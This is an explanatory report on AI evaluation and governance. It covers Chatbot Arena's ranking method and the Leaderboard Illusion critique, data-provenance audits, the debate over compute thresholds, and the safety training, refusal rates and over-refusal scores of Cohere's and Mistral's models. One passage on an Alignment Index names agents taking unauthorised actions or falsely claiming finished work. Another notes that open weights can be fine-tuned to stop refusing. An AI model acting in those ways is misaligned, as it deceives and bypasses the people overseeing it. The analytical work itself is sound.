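Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A group of universities launched it in May 2023, and it had collected about 3 million votes by spring 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were by then using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

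A plain win rate would flatter any model that met only weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

Arena's software finds the strength $\beta_i$ of each model that best fits the recorded votes and converts it into a score of $1000 + (400/\ln 10)\,\beta_i$. Ignoring ties, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their battles (single comparisons), and a model 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

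The method can rank two models that were never compared directly if shared opponents connect them. It assumes that each score comes from a fair sample of the model's results and that visitors keep asking for similar things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena's practices violated both assumptions. The paper uses records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and focuses on January 2024 to April 2025.

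### Private testing

Developers can enter an unreleased model in the Arena under a code name. To find out which developers were doing this, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the prompts should not have affected the rankings. The answers pointed to 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images.

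Models can be wrong about who made them, and the researchers couldn't identify 14 of the private entries. The three months they sampled also included the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so a different period might have put another company at the top. But the exact counts don't affect the central finding that a developer could see the results of every private variant and then release only the one that scored best.

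This inflates scores even when all the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations, or nearly 13 points, above the true value.

Real variants differ because developers train them with different data or settings. The table below compares identical variants with variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues also use. The figures assume normally distributed scores and 3,000 votes per variant.

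| Variants tested | Best score, in standard deviations above the average | Gain if variants are identical (points) | Gain if variants truly differ (points) | Luck's share of that second gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 42.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 4.3 |

When variants truly differ, most of the gain comes from Arena's voters preferring the winning variant, and they will still prefer it after release. Luck accounts for under four of the 42 points that a developer gains from 27 variants. But the ranking can still mislead, because a rival whose typical variant is 30 points stronger will usually finish below that developer if the rival enters only one.

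Singh and colleagues' own estimates of the effect are less reliable. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures come from a simulation and depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Their appendix also uses an approximation, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, that is too high for small numbers of variants, giving 2.57 standard deviations for 27 variants instead of 2.00.

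The researchers also tried it on the live site. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is quite ordinary. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, and that 38-point gap is less likely to be due to chance. These are only two pairs, but they show that choosing between versions a developer considers about equally good can move a model several places.

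### Access to prompts and the removal of models

Developers also get data from testing private variants. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt Arena sends to it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

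Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of battles. Mistral's highest daily rate was 11%, and Cohere's public Aya models never got much above 4%. Each rate comes from only 100 to 200 battles on a single day, and Arena deliberately showed new models more often, so the peaks exaggerate the usual differences.

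Prompts from one month help a developer prepare for the next because some recur. In Cohere's own records, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts recurred word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o choosing between its answers and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

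This is good evidence that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-like prompts. It doesn't show how far the model would rise on the real leaderboard, where people vote and competitors may have the same data. A month earlier, the paper *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned that models might overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be inactive or officially retired, at 88% for open-weight and 89% for open-source models, compared with 80% for proprietary ones.

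Removing a model can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change afterwards. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Korean but was removed from the Arena in 2023 would have won few votes for that skill. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The simulation shows that this distortion can occur, but not how many places on the real leaderboard were wrong.

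### Arena's reply

The organisers, whose company is now called Arena, published a point-by-point reply. Arena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues list six from Cohere and say that Cohere had tested none privately before their study. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, which the old policy evidently had not made clear.

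Arena estimated that the gain from private testing is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point estimate is close to the figure for identical variants in the table above. The Decoder reported the researchers' response that this assumes identical variants, when real ones often differ in ability. Arena replied that a larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is what a benchmark is for.

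Most of this disagreement is about what "better" means. If Arena's voters are a good guide to what users need, a developer that tries 27 variants and releases the one voters like most has improved its product. The flat MMLU scores and the Llama 4 case are reasons to doubt that they are a good guide. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in its conference version, reports that the developer with 27 private variants made one model public, in second place. In an April 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta's entry was customised to please human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version that people could download. Customers who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have received a different model from the one that earned it.

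Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Both figures are roughly right, because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' own figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena was also right that the 112% gain in the paper's abstract, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, came from an automated test and not from votes on the site.

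Cohere had an interest in the outcome, because the Arena ranks its models against those of much larger companies. The study began after Cohere staff noticed in 2024 that Arena was showing Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. Several of the proposed reforms, such as removing open and proprietary models in equal proportions, would help Cohere. The company also promoted the study heavily, giving it its own page that lists Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst among the contributors. The paper discloses the submissions and the complaint, and it has co-authors from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the paper's choice of emphasis, such as the 100-point figure, but the counts of private models and the arithmetic of choosing the best hold regardless of that interest.

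### What Arena changed

Arena has since adopted some of the paper's five recommendations. The right-hand column describes its policy in October 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No stated number; developers may test several, subject to capacity |
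| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more evenly, with priority to uncertain pairings | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

The rule on how often models appear changed in stages. In September 2025, LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, still showed a public model more often if it had a high or uncertain score. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described models as typically having an equal chance of being shown, with extra exposure for new and leading models. Under the same policy, a developer whose model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if it does not, which would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion.

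Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two other relevant changes. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often. This corrects for unequal exposure, but it can't supply votes on new kinds of prompt for models no longer on Arena. In September 2025, Arena began marking scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses the part of a private tester's advantage that comes from luck, which is the smaller part when variants differ in quality. The main objection remains because the October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants without publishing the results.

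Arena now sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that annualised revenue from this service had more than tripled from $30 million in December. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. A rule that forced customers to publish their bad results would probably make the service less attractive to them.

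The same questions now apply to safety rankings. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which scores AI agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions or claiming to have finished work they haven't. If a developer can privately test many versions and release the one with the best score, its agents may look safer than they are. The same selection effect applies when a lab runs a safety benchmark on many versions in-house and publishes only the best result.

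### Auditing training data

Developers often train models on datasets that other people assembled from older ones. Data provenance, the record of where training data came from and on what terms people may use it, can be lost in the process. For example, a university might release a set of questions for non-commercial use, and a second group might translate them and upload the result with no licence. A company that downloads the translation cannot easily discover the original restriction.

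The Data Provenance Initiative is a collaboration of AI researchers and lawyers who try to reconstruct such records. Shayne Longpre of MIT led it, and Robert Mahari of MIT and Harvard Law School was a leading member on the legal side. Cohere Labs contributed through Hooker, who was a senior author, but the project was not the lab's own.

The first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, which contained 1,858 datasets. People traced each dataset's sources, creators and licence, with some help from software. The audit team also released the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that lets developers filter the datasets by licence and summarises their origins.

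The audit found that popular dataset-sharing sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they did list had errors. The experts chose the collections for their popularity, so the rates may not hold for obscure datasets. The rates are still worrying because developers were most likely to use the popular ones.

The audit also found that data for less common languages and creative tasks was more often closed to commercial use. This matters for the multilingual safety problem that the Aya researchers faced, because a company that respects the licences has fewer examples for teaching a model good behaviour in those languages.

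*Consent in Crisis* (2024), also led by Longpre, examined the much larger web collections that developers use for the initial phase of training. It covered 14,000 web domains that appear in three of these collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The team compared each site's terms of service with its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit, and tracked how both changed over time.

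Restrictions on AI crawling rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt files barred AI crawlers from sites that supply about 5% of the text in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, such as large news sites, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These rates measure different kinds of restriction, and quoting only the 45% overstates how closed the web was to crawlers. Many sites' terms also forbade crawling that their robots.txt files allowed.

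A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and it doesn't affect text that developers have already copied. New restrictions therefore mainly affect developers that respect them and want recent material. Large companies can pay publishers for access, but mid-sized labs have less money for such deals and may have to choose between older data and legal risk.

A later paper from the initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024), extended the audit to nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of them had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used text, speech and video datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. Checking only the dataset's licence would miss most of these conflicts. LG AI Research later built a system that automates tracing datasets back to their sources.

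A clean licence record lets outsiders check what data a developer used. A lab that can't say where its data came from will also have trouble finding out why its model learned something harmful. But a clean record doesn't make a model safe, since legal text can still contain instructions for fraud.

### Hooker's argument against compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then test and red-team the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

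In her sole-authored essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this judgement with some sympathy. Her argument starts with the two assumptions behind a threshold: that more training computation makes a model more dangerous, and that a fixed number can mark where the extra danger begins.

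She then points out that the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Better data, better training methods and training on stronger models' answers all allow small models to outperform much larger ones. Her examples include her own lab's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperformed the older 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. A compute threshold that covers the most capable models one year may therefore miss equally capable ones two years later.

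Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by having it reason at length, write several answers and keep the best, or look things up in a store of documents. None of this counts towards a training compute threshold, although it can change what the model could do for someone with bad intentions.

Finally, Hooker argued that researchers can forecast fairly well how extra computation will reduce a model's average error in predicting text, but are much worse at forecasting when it will acquire a particular skill, such as finding weaknesses in software. So nobody could have known in advance whether serious risk would begin at $10^{25}$ operations, or at a tenth or ten times as many. She recommended thresholds that change as the field advances, for instance by covering a top percentile of each year's models. She also wanted regulators to combine computation with other measures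 of risk and to set separate limits for specialised models, such as those trained on biological data.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a more modest use of thresholds. They argue that computation only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not measure risk precisely. Tests of what those models can do may then show that many need no further rules. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate without access to the model. Few other measures are as cheap or can be known as early. Heim and Koessler agree that thresholds are not sufficient alone and call for more research on how to update them.

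*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar view, describing thresholds as simple and clean but imprecise. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can release them. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's worry about dangerous models below the threshold, because those models never reach the later tests. The AI Act partly addresses this by allowing the European Commission to designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but the Commission would first have to notice the model.

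A fixed compute threshold may also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed $10^{26}$. An agency that can examine ten models a year would need some other way to choose among them. Hooker's moving threshold would keep the number manageable, but a model that needed close examination in 2025 could fall below the threshold in 2028 only because other models had grown, without becoming any less dangerous.

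*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that any threshold that included computation after training would depend on how people use a model as well as how the developer built it, and use is harder for a regulator to check. But performance can level off as computation during use increases, and someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it.

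In 2026, the main compute thresholds in force were the EU's, at $10^{25}$, and California's and South Korea's, both at $10^{26}$. California's is in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and South Korea's is in the decree implementing its AI Basic Act. Both acts took effect that January. The US federal government had dropped its own two thresholds, which were also $10^{26}$. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that contained the first, and in May 2025 his administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that contained the second.

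### Where a mid-sized model falls

A standard rule estimates training computation as

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For every token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. "Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

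Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and assume that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{24}$$

This is 59% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's and South Korea's. Such estimates are uncertain mainly because developers often keep the number of training tokens secret. The same model would reach the EU's threshold if it were trained on about 34 trillion tokens. Under a recital of the AI Act, the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data also counts, but the simple rule leaves out both. An outsider can therefore conclude only that this model is probably below the EU's threshold.

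Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For this model, that is less than $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the weights were open, someone could train the model to stop refusing requests and hardly change the total. The threshold treats both versions alike, although the one without refusals is clearly more dangerous.

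A threshold at this level places few duties on mid-sized labs, so Hooker's criticism did not obviously serve Cohere's interests. Her proposals for composite measures and lower thresholds in specialised fields could have brought more of Cohere's models under regulation. But a threshold that rose as the industry advanced would keep a company like Cohere below it for longer.

### After Hooker left Cohere

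Hooker and Sudip Roy, a senior Cohere engineer, left in September 2025 and founded Adaption Labs in San Francisco, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs*. BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup* describes the company's aim as building efficient AI that keeps learning and adapting. The company had raised $50 million by February 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, calls it a bet on smaller, smarter models. Hooker now has a financial stake in the view that size matters less than people think, though she published the essay more than a year before she founded the company.

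Her successor at Cohere Labs is Marzieh Fadaee, previously a staff research scientist there. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reports that Fadaee planned to work with Joelle Pineau, Cohere's new chief AI officer, on the lab's next phase. Fadaee was a senior author of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and a co-author of the Aya red-teaming paper, so the lab kept expertise in evaluation and multilingual safety. Tiny Aya and the volunteers' tests of its safeguards, both from 2026, continue that multilingual work.

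Hooker's work on regulation was more of an individual effort, since she wrote the compute essay alone, and other researchers have continued the debate. The Data Provenance Initiative depended less on Cohere because its leaders were at MIT.

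## How does Cohere train and test its commercial models for safety?

*Command A* (2025), a technical report, is the fullest public account of safety training by Cohere's commercial teams. It covers a model with 111 billion parameters that works in 23 languages. Cohere sells access to the model and lets researchers download its weights for non-commercial use. The company has published much less about the safety of Command A+, which it released in May 2026.

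### What the models should refuse

Command A's safety training covers five kinds of content: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. The model may give facts about these subjects, such as suicide statistics, but should not write anything that supports, encourages or enables harm. Neither the list nor the published safety scores include a category for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

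Customers who use the model through Cohere's servers can choose between two safety modes, each adding an instruction to the prompt. Cohere's documentation page *Safety Modes* gives the wording. The default, contextual mode, allows information and creative writing about violence, hate, misinformation or sex, but nothing that could "directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes". Strict mode rules out those subjects, along with swearing and instructions for illegal or regulated activities. Both modes forbid child sexual abuse material, and for older models both also forbade generating lottery numbers.

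Cohere illustrates the difference with the request "Explain in gory detail how people died of the plague." In strict mode, the model declines because the details may cause distress. In contextual mode, it names the bacterium, explains how fleas carried it and describes how the victims suffered. A downloaded copy with no safety instruction should also answer, since Cohere wants the model to give factual information in that setting. If a user requests an erotic story, strict mode and the downloaded copy should both refuse, but contextual mode allows sexual content.

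Cohere's software applies contextual mode whenever a request includes documents or tools, even if the customer has selected strict mode. For example, if a publisher selects strict mode for a children's encyclopedia that answers from its own articles, a child who asks about the plague may get a gory answer unless the publisher adds its own instructions. This is a serious limitation because Cohere promotes its models mainly for work with documents and tools. Cohere also warns that the modes are not optimised for Command A Reasoning when its reasoning is switched on.

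### Training a safety expert

Before the initial training, Cohere removed websites known for child abuse material or sexual content, and used a classifier to filter out low-quality text. For the later stages, Cohere's annotators and outside specialists labelled examples of good and bad answers. Language models added variety by writing in the voices of people with different identities and beliefs. The models also reworded answers to fit Cohere's refusal policy, under which the model should not apologise for refusing, although the strict-mode refusal in Cohere's documentation begins with "I'm sorry".

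Much of this data shows the model refusing, which could teach it to refuse requests it should answer. Cohere therefore mixed in requests for information on sensitive subjects and harmless requests worded like harmful ones. "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" would be an example of the second kind.

The team then trained six specialised copies of the model, called experts, including one for safety. Like the Aya researchers, they found SFT more efficient than preference training at making the model safe, but preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. The second stage of the safety expert's training therefore combined SFT on safe answers to harmful requests with training on preference pairs that rewarded helpfulness.

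For the pairs, Cohere used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. In its basic form, and with the same log-ratio $r(y)$ as in the DPO formula for Aya, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(r(y_+) - r(y_-) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 - \log \pi_\theta(y_s|x_s)$$

Here $y_+$ might be advice on camera settings for the night portrait and $y_-$ a refusal, while $y_s$ is a safe answer to a harmful request $x_s$. The first term is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 if $\beta = 0.1$. If the gap is already 7, DPO still rewards widening it, but IPO pulls it back towards 5. IPO should therefore make the model less likely to learn an extreme preference from a few pairs. In Cohere's tests, IPO and DPO performed about equally well.

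Cohere merged the six experts by weighted averaging, so giving more weight to the safety expert left less for others, such as code or mathematics. In a final phase called polishing, Cohere trained the merged model on answers that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) had scored highly. Cohere reports that polishing did more than any other stage to help the model respond both safely and helpfully, although its main purpose was to improve style and general quality.

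### Harmful answers and over-refusal

Cohere tested the model without any safety instruction by giving it prompts designed to draw out the five kinds of harmful content. Another language model judged the answers, and Cohere used human annotations to check that such automated judgements matched people's. It measured over-refusal with an internal set of prompts and with XSTest, the public test that Cohere Labs also used for Tiny Aya. The table's figures are percentages, and the second column of figures is a plain average of the five category scores that Cohere published.

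| Model | Safe answers, published overall score | Safe answers, average of five categories | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 70.4 | 73.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 80.0 | 90.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 71.4 | 77.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 65.6 | 72.1 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
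| Mistral Large 2 | 45.7 | 49.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 40.5 | 44.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Command R+ Refresh (older Cohere model) | 30.2 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 6.8 | 24.1 |

Cohere defines the overall score as an average with equal weight for each category. The published scores of the small models, such as Gemma, match this definition, but those of all the large models are lower than their category averages. Command A is third among the large models either way, but the gap between it and Claude is about 10 points in the published scores and 17 in the category averages.

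The improvement over Cohere's older model is large, but Qwen gave more safe answers than Command A and refused fewer harmless requests on both tests. Qwen's lead in safe answers comes from sexual content, where it scored 91.6% against Command A's 63.1%. Command A did slightly better on the other four categories combined. Cohere built the internal over-refusal test by looking for weaknesses in Command R+ Refresh, so that test may be especially hard for Cohere's models, but XSTest doesn't have that bias.

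Command A's weakest category was self-harm, where 61.2% of its answers were safe, compared with 90.4% of Claude's. On child sexual exploitation and abuse, 87.5% of Command A's answers were safe. Cohere's documentation describes its protections against content that endangers children as "always operative". That can only mean that customers cannot switch them off, because they sometimes failed in the test.

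Cohere also compared the models' answers in pairs, and Command A beat every large rival by a wide margin. A panel of language models picked the safer answer, or the better one if both were equally safe. Claude won 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A, partly because it often gave non-specific refusals where Command A engaged with the subject. The result helps customers who want good answers on sensitive subjects, but it mixes safety with quality. The panel agreed with people 77.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

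For each safety mode, Cohere tested its models on one set of requests they should answer and another they should refuse. It published each model's over-refusal rate and an accuracy figure, which is the mean of the model's success rates on the two sets. These two figures give the share of forbidden requests that each model refused, which for Command A in contextual mode is $2 \times 75.4 - (100 - 8.3) = 59.1\%$.

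| Model | Contextual: permitted requests refused | Contextual: forbidden requests refused | Strict: permitted requests refused | Strict: forbidden requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 8.3 | 59.1 | 10.2 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.1 | 75.1 | 10.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 76.9 | 10.4 | 84.2 |
| Mistral Large | 8.9 | 50.1 | 8.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.1 | 54.5 | 1.2 | 57.8 |
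| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.6 | 25.4 | 4.0 | 39.8 |

The modes clearly change Command A's behaviour. But contextual mode, which is the default and the only choice with documents or tools, let through about four in ten of the requests it should have stopped. Cohere says that Command A is on the Pareto frontier in both modes, which means that no relevant competitor did better at both answering and refusing. In strict mode, Claude refused more of the forbidden requests, so this claim depends on Command A's 0.2-point advantage in over-refusal. Command A probably also benefited from having been trained on Cohere's instructions, which the other models received without that training.

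Cohere tested multilingual safety in nine languages. It machine-translated prompts about misinformation and about violence and hate, and native-level annotators then corrected the translations and made them more natural. These edits avoid some of the translation problems in the Aya work, but the test leaves out self-harm and both kinds of sexual content.

Cohere also tested its models for bias in hiring. The models summarised how well a CV fitted a job, and Cohere checked whether the summaries changed in tone or readability when it altered the candidate's race or gender. Command A showed no significant differences by gender and failed about 1% of the checks for race. The test is realistic for a model sold to businesses, but Cohere notes that the search stage, which determines whose CVs reach the model, has more influence on the fairness of the whole process.

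### Safety that depends on the customer

Cohere's safety team explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), apparently first titled *The Enterprise Guide to AI Safety*. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the company's head of AI safety, and her colleague Maximilian Mozes argue that "Blanket universal standards won't work" because the right behaviour depends on who uses a system and for what. In hiring, for example, wrongly rejecting a good candidate does more harm than interviewing a weak one, while in content moderation, wrongly deleting posts can silence a whole minority.

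The guide also distinguishes harm in a single answer from harm that appears only across many, such as a system that never writes stories about gay couples. Red-teaming can find the first kind but often misses the second. The guide gives little weight to loss of control. It calls work on AI alignment "emerging speculative thinking" and says that most scientists are critical of it. Cohere's frontier model framework (Cohere, 2025) is similarly customer-centred and describes how the company helps businesses build safe products.

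The argument works well for a newspaper or a bank that wants to prevent harm and knows its own users. The newspaper may need an accurate summary of an extremist's manifesto, while the bank's customer service system has no reason to provide one. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes also say that tests on a model don't reliably predict harm in the products built on it. By their reasoning, a customer cannot determine from Command A's scores how safe its finished system will be.

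Cohere cannot know the setting in which an open-weight model will be used. It acknowledges this for Command A and relies on the model's default behaviour, which will be too strict for some novelists and too permissive for a primary school. Well-meaning users can correct either problem with instructions, but malicious users can also write instructions, and can weaken the model's refusals with further training. The safety team's argument therefore supports limits on the gravest harms in every setting, though nobody can guarantee that those limits will hold once the weights are public.

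This problem grew with Command A+. Cohere (2026) released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, and aimed it at governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Cohere's *Usage Policy* lets the company suspend an abusive customer's access to its services, but the company cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Even paying customers mostly run the models on their own systems, where Cohere cannot see what they ask. Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes suggested tracking users' behaviour as an alternative to blocking outputs, but when a model runs on a customer's own systems, only the customer can do that.

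In its documentation for Command A+, Cohere lists safety modes and says it filtered toxic and harmful material from the training data, but gives no safety scores. The model card that Cohere Labs published with the weights in May 2026 has no safety section. Cohere's earlier *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* reported results on BOLD, a public set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for social bias.

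### Outside help and outside checks

Cohere buys red-teaming and training data from Alice (formerly ActiveFence), which is also a client of AI21. Alice's experts attack new features and models before release and supply annotated harmful prompts. In Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), Goldfarb-Tarrant says that this reduced "time to mitigation" by 38% within three months. Alice wrote the case study to win customers, and it omits how the start and end of mitigation were defined, how many problems Cohere counted, and how long fixes took before, so the time saved could be minutes or days.

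Faster fixes are valuable, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful answers remain. The case study also describes Alice's data as a source for both training and evaluation. If similar prompts appear in both, the tests will overstate how well the model handles new attacks. Alice doesn't say whether Cohere keeps the training and evaluation prompts separate.

Cohere also contributed to the AI Safety Benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests for comparing models. Most of Cohere's own results use private prompts, which is their main weakness, and a shared benchmark could address it. But the Command A report lists only XSTest and internal datasets as its safety tests, so it gives no score on the MLCommons benchmark.

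No outside group appears to have reproduced Command A's safety scores. The XSTest result would be the easiest to check, because the test and the model's weights are public. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests of harmful answers or safety modes without Cohere's prompts. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) tested an early Command model more than a year before Command A came out.

Some informal outside evidence suggests that Cohere's models have improved. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) first used an older Command model to write replies to hate speech, but replaced it after it produced hate speech and explicit language itself. The replacement was Command R7B, a small model from late 2024, chosen partly because a newer model would allow a fair comparison with its rivals. The paper did not measure how often either Cohere model failed.

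## What has Mistral AI published on safety?

Mistral's published safety work is mostly about classifiers that run alongside a model, and customers decide how strict they are. The company already favoured optional safeguards when it released its first model in September 2023. Cohere, by comparison, trains refusals into its commercial models and publishes scores for them.

### An optional instruction

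*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat version of the model fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, but no separate safety training. The paper also offers developers a short prompt to place before a conversation, with instructions to help "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content.

With the instruction, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the team's test. The paper doesn't describe the prompts or give a refusal rate without the instruction, so readers can't tell how much difference it made. The instruction slightly reduced general quality, lowering the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 6.84 to 6.58. The instruction Meta had written for Llama 2 lowered it to 6.38. The paper gives only one example of over-refusal. When asked how to kill a Linux process, Mistral 7B gave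 the right command, while Llama 2 treated the request as harmful and refused.

The team also had the model sort prompts into acceptable ones and three unacceptable kinds (illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified legal, medical or financial advice). On a balanced set of adversarial and ordinary prompts, Jiang and colleagues report that 99.4% of the prompts the model classed as acceptable were acceptable (precision), and that it classed 95.6% of the acceptable prompts correctly (recall). At those rates, for every 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model would wrongly flag 44 acceptable ones and let about six adversarial ones through.

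Most prompts on a real service are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, the model would, at those error rates, miss about six of them and flag about 4,400 harmless prompts, so about four in five of its alarms would be false.

### From scores to blocked requests

Mistral launched a moderation classifier, built on its 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, on 7 November 2024. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), the company used the same service to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat. Mistral trained the classifier on 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean, and taught it to judge the last message in the context of the preceding conversation. For example, "How much would I need?" is harmless after a question about flour, but not after one about sleeping pills.

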